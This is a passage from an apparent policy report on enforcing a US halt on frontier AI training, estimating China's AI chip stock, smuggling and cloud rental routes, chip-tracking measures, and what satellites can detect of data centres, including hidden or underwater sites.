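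China can retaliate. In 2025 it cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume some Nvidia sales to get the shipments restarted, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. A total US cutoff would presumably provoke a stronger response.

The United States has also not completely cut off chip sales to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, notes that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. Shipments then stalled in "regulatory limbo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. A year later Washington was still considering H200 exports case by case. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Congress was close to banning sales of Blackwell,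 the next generation of chips, for at least 18 months.

### How many chips does China have?

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of this computing power and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That would give Chinese companies the equivalent of about a million H100s.

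ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much higher figure. Aqib Zakaria, writing for this newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the chips that Chinese developers could have obtained by every route:

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
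| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The two counts differ mainly in what they include. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and for Chinese production it counts only Huawei, which made about 700,000 of the 904,000 in Zakaria's count. Those 700,000 plus the 460,000 bought legally make 1.16 million, or just under 6% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate where chips ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the world's AI computing power in China and 72% in the United States. Zakaria's total is more useful for assessing a halt because it covers what Chinese developers can use.

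In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backward from demand to estimate how many chips China has acquired. He estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Since chips that serve users are busy only part of the time, he divided by 55% to get 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at a given moment, with the rest in transit, newly installed, held in reserve or idle between runs. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million, close to Zakaria's total, which Corvino quotes as about 2.7 million.

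The match is only somewhat reassuring, because Corvino's estimate depends on the share of chips he assumes are working. His method gives 5.6 million if that share is 10% and 1.9 million if it is 30%. He chose 20% based on conversations and other people's guesses, and he admits that the two matching estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Either way, China has little AI computing power compared with the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost as many as Zakaria finds inside China. The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of the year.

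### What would a total cutoff leave in place?

Suppose the United States and its allies stopped every shipment tomorrow. The formula for the size of a training run gives the capacity that would remain. Analysts define an H100-equivalent by 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, but developers have usually trained at 16-bit precision, which is more exact and half as fast. Taking the lower total of 2.7 million, and assuming that the chips reach 35% of their peak speed for 100 days,

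C = 2,700,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is more than twenty times the compute of the largest runs of 2025, but it includes chips rented abroad, which Washington and its partners could cut off by closing accounts. The chips inside China, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s, would still provide about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which these chips could provide in about an hour and a half.

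No developer could use all the chips inside China at once. They belong to many companies, many are in use serving customers, and the different makes do not work well together. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a tenth of the chips inside China would be enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than the largest runs of 2025. Even the 128,000 H100-equivalents that Corvino assigns to training could just about match those runs if a single developer had them all.

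A cutoff today would also take years to wear down the Chinese stock of chips. Chips do fail, and Nvidia would not repair smuggled ones, but IFP found that developers have typically used a generation of chips for frontier training for about four years.

### Can China make its own?

China can make its own AI chips, but so far it makes few by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

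Memory is the main bottleneck. Of those 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 to contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the tasks they do well, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Even the 240,000 may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as of 25 November, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Prices also point to a severe shortage. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT in September, up 20% to 50% from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of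 $20,000. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and has nearly seven times the 950DT's peak speed.

Huawei's software is another obstacle to training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, but could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A cutoff would give Chinese developers a strong reason to fix these problems. Opponents of export controls often argue that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency in this way. IFP replies that the Chinese government subsidises its chip industry and reserves part of the market for it whatever the US does. IFP is probably right about chip manufacturing, but the opponents' argument is harder to dismiss for software, which improves as demanding customers use it.

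With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. One percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 is about a million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is almost nine times the size of the largest runs of 2025. Huawei's low output relative to Nvidia's would help America stay ahead, but a halt would have to prevent that run however many more chips Americans owned.

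### Rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country, which was generally legal under the export rules in force in April 2026. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies rent a little over a million H100-equivalents this way, though this is the least certain part of his count. Much of that computing power comes from data centres in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would tell him.

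He doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems mistaken, because the chips constantly exchange data with each other during training but need to exchange very little with the developer's head office. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025).

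Washington has since restricted part of this route. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chip purchases by any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is based, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the venture capital firm Wing VC. The rule covers new purchases. It would not remove chips already in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, or stop a Malaysian company from renting its own chips to Chinese customers.

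Cutting off cloud access may be the best way for the United States to halt foreign training, because it is the only one that quickly takes away chips already in use. American providers could close accounts within hours of an order. Malaysian-owned and Singaporean-owned providers would have to be persuaded, but they need Nvidia's next generation of chips, so a threat to withhold those might be enough. Both kinds of provider would first have to know who their customers really are. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but it never took effect. A developer that expected the cutoff could also copy its model to China beforehand and continue training there on fewer chips.

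### What smuggling shows about tracking chips

Chip smuggling is a useful test of whether the US government can track the hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled to China. For one, its researchers listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 that chips had been diverted there. These covered about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in two cases. In the first, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the second, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could later account for only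 about 86,000. The researchers reduced the figures to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased them to allow for undetected smuggling. Their median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The resale method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000, and then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000. The final estimate combines the resale and diversion methods, with more weight on diversion.

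The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has a good way to determine. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at a rate of 10%.

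Other evidence suggests that much smuggling goes unseen. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

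All this happened while the United States was trying to stop it, the seller was cooperating, and the countries involved were mostly friendly. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.2 million that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Even the low end of 290,000 would be enough for a training run of almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if one developer held all the chips.

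The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government, which knows more than it publishes. The Commerce Department held some of the Supermicro shipments long before prosecutors announced charges. The smugglers also sold mostly to scattered buyers, while anyone planning a frontier training run would have to gather the chips in a few places, where other methods might detect them. Even so, an agency that relied on sales and customs records could not determine how many chips China has. Whether purchases can help identify particular projects is a separate question.

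### Location checks and expiring licences

A chip could help with its own tracking. Location verification is a technical check on where a chip is, usually based on how long it takes to answer a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if a server at a known place gets an answer after time t, the chip's distance d must satisfy

d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t / 2.

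A chip that answers a server within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. If a smuggler moved a chip from Johor to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, its answers would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could delay an answer to make the chip look further away, but not closer. The chip would also need to sign its answer with a secret key, so that another machine could not reply in its place.

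The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections or company statements as well as location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calls the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though Nvidia has not confirmed this.

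In November the bill was one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the annual defence bill. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills, probably the same three, but Congress had not yet passed the package. MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October about its Fleet Intelligence software in connection with chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Data centre owners choose whether to install that software, so a smuggler can leave it off.

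Time-limited licences would go further. The manufacturer would build each chip to stop, or slow down sharply, unless it regularly received a new code from whoever controlled the licence. A code might last for 30 days or for a certain number of operations. A smuggled chip would become useless within weeks, and a government could enforce a halt by declining to renew licences. No law requires such licences for AI chips, and no major chipmaker sells AI chips that depend on a government's renewal. Nvidia has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its products, and foreign customers would have an obvious reason to buy from someone else. Attackers would also have a strong reason to target the licence system, since anyone who stole the signing keys could issue codes or withhold them.

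Neither measure would do much about chips already installed. Manufacturers cannot add a tamper-resistant circuit to a chip they have already sold. They could add some checks through a software update, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. If a chip in China stopped responding, the US government would learn only that it was missing, which it would usually have suspected already. Huawei's chips would never carry American controls. Covering existing chips would take something like a chip register under a treaty.

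Controls on new chips could still matter soon. The new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If every new American chip carried a licence from now on, licensed chips would probably provide most of the world's computing power within about a year. The older chips in China would become a small share of the total, but they could still train a model as large as they can now.

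### Would Chinese developers catch up?

If only American companies stopped training, Chinese developers would be chasing a target that no longer moved. The estimates of their delay discussed earlier ranged from a few months to two years, and a calculation from hardware gives a similar answer. Suppose the last American run before the halt used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, somewhat less than ten times the largest runs of 2025, and that a Chinese company matched it with 200,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation:

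T = 3 × 10^27 / (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 43 million seconds,

or about 500 days. If better algorithms halved the computation, the run would take eight months. If Beijing also made companies pool their hardware and tripled the number of chips, it would take less than three. The company would need additional time for experiments, and if Chinese labs really do learn a lot from the outputs of American models, they would have to work out more for themselves as they neared the frontier.

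A halt at home could also make it harder to keep chips away from China. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. If the leading companies stopped frontier training, they could use some of the freed chips to serve more customers, but they would probably order fewer new ones. Nvidia would then press even harder for permission to sell abroad, and Washington would have to tighten export controls against stronger industry opposition.

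Under a strict cutoff, Chinese developers could still match the American frontier but would struggle to go far beyond it by adding hardware. A run ten times larger, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, would need about 10 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, more than five times Zakaria's count of the chips inside China. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, so a run of that size might have to wait until about then. Training at 8-bit precision would halve the number of chips needed, and better algorithms could reduce it much further.

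## What can satellites see of a large training run?

Satellites can probably find any data centre big enough for a frontier training run, unless its owner has worked hard to hide it. They are much less likely to find sites a hundredth of that size. Whatever the site's size, satellite images show the building and its machinery but not what the chips inside are computing.

### How big is the site?

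Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out the physical size of a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about three times as large as the largest runs of 2025. Parshall assumes that the developer trains on H100s at 8-bit precision, where each chip peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Training at 16-bit precision would take twice as many chips. If the run lasts 740 days, the developer needs

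N = 10^27 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 chips.

An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60%. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the site draws 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes use. On the same assumptions, finishing the training run in 100 days would require about 146,000 chips and 235 MW.

The figure of 740 days comes from a rule about how long a run can be before it stops being worthwhile. If a run takes too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish first. The longest run worth starting is

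T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a treaty that held growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, T would be about two years. At recent growth rates it is only four and a half months, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would then need about 107,000 chips and 170 MW. A unilateral halt would probably slow progress less than a treaty, so a secret developer would face something in between. But the rule assumes that the developer is trying to win a race. A government that simply wanted a particular model could accept a longer run and build a smaller site.

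Parshall estimates that the 32 MW site needs at least 4,000 square metres for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling, which together would fit on a football pitch. At the same ratio, the 235 MW site would need about five pitches. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the larger site must remove about 235 MW of heat continuously. It needs rows of large outdoor fans or cooling towers, and a substation to bring in the power.

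Google has a data centre of about this size in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in a public directory of AI data centres, estimates that its three buildings hold 237 MW of computing equipment, with chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s. That is somewhat more than the 100-day run would need. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in November 2021. The first building was operating by April 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the third was operating in June 2026. An agency that watched the site from the start would have had more than two years' warning before anyone could train there.

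The warning time can be much shorter if the building already exists. Elon Musk's company xAI put its first Colossus cluster into a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had it running in about four months.

### Optical, thermal and radar images

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and cannot see through cloud. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, which is enough to spot cleared land or a new roof. At 50 centimetres, an analyst can pick out substations and generators, and at 30 centimetres or better, they can count the fans on a cooling unit. Companies sell images this sharp for hundreds or thousands of dollars each, a trivial cost for an intelligence agency.

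Thermal satellites are useful for telling whether a finished site is running. They record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they also work at night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data centre may stand out because its chips and cooling run around the clock, so its temperature changes little over the day.

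Until recently, thermal images were too coarse for this. Each thermal pixel from the American satellite Landsat-8 is 100 metres wide, about the width of a large data hall. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu cites an image of a refinery in Santiago de Cuba, taken two days before the Cuban government announced that the plant had restarted. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes an earlier SatVu image that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu, which sells the images, chose both examples, and independent researchers have published little on how well the method works for AI data centres.

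Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes. The usual technique, synthetic aperture radar, works through cloud and in darkness. It shows the shapes of buildings, ships and large equipment but does not measure heat. For data centres, it is probably most useful for following construction in places that are often cloudy.

### How analysts find and measure data centres

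Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The second is backup generators, which look like shipping containers without fans and stand in a row along the building. The third is a nearby substation. American substations are usually open grey lots full of cables and metal frames, but Chinese operators often put theirs inside a building, where satellites cannot see the equipment.

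Epoch AI's researchers usually find a site by starting from a company announcement, a news story or a database, and rarely by searching at random. In one case, the New York Times had reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and the researchers learned that some were in Madison County. In images of the county, they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Permits can then show the number of generators, and sometimes the owner.

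Epoch AI, a small research group with no access to secrets, has used this method to catalogue 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimates that they contain 46% of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency should be able to do better because it has better satellites and more analysts.

But 46% is not the chance that Epoch AI would find a secret site. Most of the data centres are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. The group also concentrates on the biggest sites and says it has probably missed many data centres below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings are another gap in its coverage, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

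The evidence from China is more relevant to a unilateral halt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces the growth of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, largely from seven high-resolution images. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Epoch AI could tell because the images showed coloured streaks around some of the cooling fans, which appear when an object moves while a satellite is photographing it. Later images showed cars parked outside and water vapour over the towers. By August 2026 the site had 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about six months.

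Huawei built the Horinger site openly, though. It held an official ceremony when work began, and a local government announced that one of the buildings was complete. Epoch AI also relied on reports about which chips Huawei was installing and how many racks were full, neither of which is visible from orbit. Satellites can follow a Chinese data centre well once analysts know where to look, but Horinger is weaker evidence that analysts would have found the site from imagery alone.

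The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, argues that optical images are better for checking known sites than for finding new ones, because even a very large data centre can look like any other big industrial building. In April 2025 the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, declared its steel structures complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from an aircraft revealed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had sought permits for 15.

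Analysts estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and measuring the fans. Epoch AI's model converts these into cooling capacity, using the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implies. Yet Epoch AI estimates that each building there has only 79 MW of computing equipment. Presumably much of the cooling is spare capacity, so analysts who relied on the towers alone could overestimate the number of chips.

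Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It adjusted its model to fit some of the test cases, so the error on an unfamiliar foreign site may be larger. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can also cause larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an impossible figure for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. For Colossus, the estimates ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Errors of this size matter little to an agency that wants to know whether a site could hold a frontier run, but they would matter a lot to one trying to show that a country had slightly exceeded a limit.

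### How small a site can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small forbidden training runs can get before each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. Enforcers must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, track new chips, and find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the forbidden runs get smaller, finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first.

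Satellites can spot a large training run mostly because of its cooling. The table gives their assessment of four sizes of site, with power at about 1 kilowatt per chip before cooling. The last column uses Parshall's assumptions to estimate how much computation each site could complete in a year.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Largest run in a year (FLOP) |
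|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Yes | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chiller plants, unusually large for the building | Mostly | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Unlikely | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as supermarkets and offices. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and can use cooling units of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

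The main test of these limits is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show that the classifier always misses small data centres, since a method that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range.

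Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They say it proves that detection is possible at that size but does not rule out detecting smaller sites, since intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. Parshall also says satellites readily detect sites above 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for that figure, so it is not independent support.

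A search must also avoid too many false alarms. If an agency scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would have to rule out a thousand innocent sites by other means. False alarms are manageable in a search for large data centres, because there are few enough for analysts to study individually. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. A search for sites that small would also have to consider millions of shops, clinics and offices with similar cooling.

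### Deliberate concealment

All these limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centres, an agency cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment.

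The number of chips produced sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden training run. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a run far larger than any in 2025, so the limit offers little reassurance. It also relies on purchase records and has little to do with satellites.

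A state could disguise a data centre as ordinary industry. Parshall counts roughly fifty industrial sites in the United States that use enough power to mask a 32 MW load, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel and chemicals. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium, so it presumably has many more. Cooling towers and substations would look normal at such a site. Analysts might still notice that a plant had more cooling than its output required, but they would need a reason to study it.

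A state could also build underground. Satellites can record the digging and the removal of rock, but work on a mine or a railway tunnel looks much the same. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help confirm a suspicion, but someone has to place them near the suspected site, so they can't be used to search a whole country. Aircraft take sharper photographs than satellites and can view a building from the side, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think satellite images would be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but a unilateral halt would have to do without those inspections.

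*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether data centres could be hidden underwater. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centres off Hainan. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier cluster. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules, each bigger than any that outsiders have verified in operation.

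Such a site would be very hard to detect once it was running. Seawater blocks both light and radar, and the current carries the heat away. Suppose that the capsules cover a strip 100 metres wide and warm the top 10 metres of the sea. Each cubic metre of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by 1 °C. To spread 200 MW of heat without raising the temperature by more than 0.3 °C, which natural variation would hide, the current needs a speed of only

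v = 200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second,

about an eighth of walking pace. Most coastal currents are faster than this. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres, usually inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency.

Construction and repairs would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that an underwater site would need. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the capsules. Repairs would be a constant problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip,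 a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians often fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build an underwater site if it accepted high costs and long delays, but would find it easier to hide one underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

This is reassuring only about concealment on the seabed. Nobody has published a comparable study of underground or disguised sites, which Teague and colleagues consider the more likely choices.

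### What the chips are doing

Satellite images cannot tell training from inference, because the same chips, under the same roof, turn the same electricity into heat either way.

Even distinguishing AI from other kinds of computing is difficult, and Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to manage it. Epoch AI's work suggests they are slightly too pessimistic about the largest sites, because AI chips need so much cooling. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that only two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI. But bitcoin miners also fill large buildings with chips that use a lot of power, and the thermal image from Rockdale could easily be mistaken for one of an AI data centre.

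Thermal images taken at different times might help distinguish training from serving users, because user demand falls at night while a training run continues at full power. But training also pauses, operators can fill quiet hours with other work, and cooling systems respond slowly to changes in load. A satellite also passes over only occasionally and would miss patterns that repeat within seconds or minutes, though an electricity meter might record them.

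China could tell Washington that the Horinger site was serving customers, then use it for a frontier training run. This would require no new construction, and the fans would run as before. China already has many known sites, so it may not need a secret one to evade a halt.

Analysts can still use images to put an upper limit on how much computation a site could perform. With 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, Horinger can perform at most about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the US government cared only about runs of 10^28 FLOP or more, it could disregard Horinger for now, as long as Huawei was not combining the site with others. If it wanted to stop runs of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to worry about what Horinger's chips were doing every day, because they could finish one in less than three weeks.

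### Falling thresholds

Existing proposals for AI agreements differ widely on which runs to forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that set a firm limit on total training computation. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. A paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues on a "pause button" for AI sets it at 10^25. MIRI's proposed treaty has the lowest limit, at 10^24.

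The larger the run, the easier it would be for satellites to find. On Parshall's assumptions, a developer willing to wait a year could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP with 40,000 H100s and 64 MW, and satellites would have a good chance of finding the site. A run of 10^25 would take 400 chips and about 640 kilowatts, well below the size at which Clymer's classifier failed. A run of 10^24 would take 40 chips, or five standard servers, and about as much electricity as 50 American homes, which is too little for any satellite to find. MIRI's treaty also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, which about 150 chips could finish in ten days.

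MIRI's treaty can set such a low limit because it doesn't depend on satellites. Scher and colleagues would instead have governments track chips and monitor how their owners use them. The United States could do this alone only for new American chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a regime that tracks every new chip has to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Without China's cooperation, the US would have to keep searching indefinitely.

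Any limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. According to Parshall, algorithmic efficiency currently triples each year and might grow by 50% a year under a strict treaty. The table applies both rates to the 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP, assuming the developer continues to use H100s.

| Years from now | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146,000 chips, 235 MW | 146,000 chips, 235 MW |
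| 1 | 49,000 chips, 78 MW | 97,000 chips, 156 MW |
| 2 | 16,000 chips, 26 MW | 65,000 chips, 104 MW |
| 3 | 5,400 chips, 9 MW | 43,000 chips, 69 MW |
| 4 | 1,800 chips, 3 MW | 29,000 chips, 46 MW |

The site would drop below 10 MW in about three years at the current rate, or almost eight at the slower rate. The true rate would probably lie between the two, because a unilateral halt would stop frontier training in the United States, but Chinese researchers would continue to improve their algorithms and American academics might continue to publish theirs. A developer who could wait a year for the result would need only about a quarter as many chips at every stage.

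Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a training run needs an even smaller site. Epoch AI expects the computing power of Google's Omaha site to grow about 4.5-fold between now and late 2028, while its power capacity grows by only two-thirds. Chinese developers benefit less. Horinger has the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt of computing equipment, compared with about 840 at Omaha. The same run on Huawei's chips would therefore need a site with nearly twice the power, so export controls that keep China on less efficient chips also make its data centres easier to see.

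Satellites will probably remain good at finding the largest runs, since frontier developers keep building bigger sites. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to keep working even when developers use relatively small clusters.

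## What can intercepted signals and computer access reveal?

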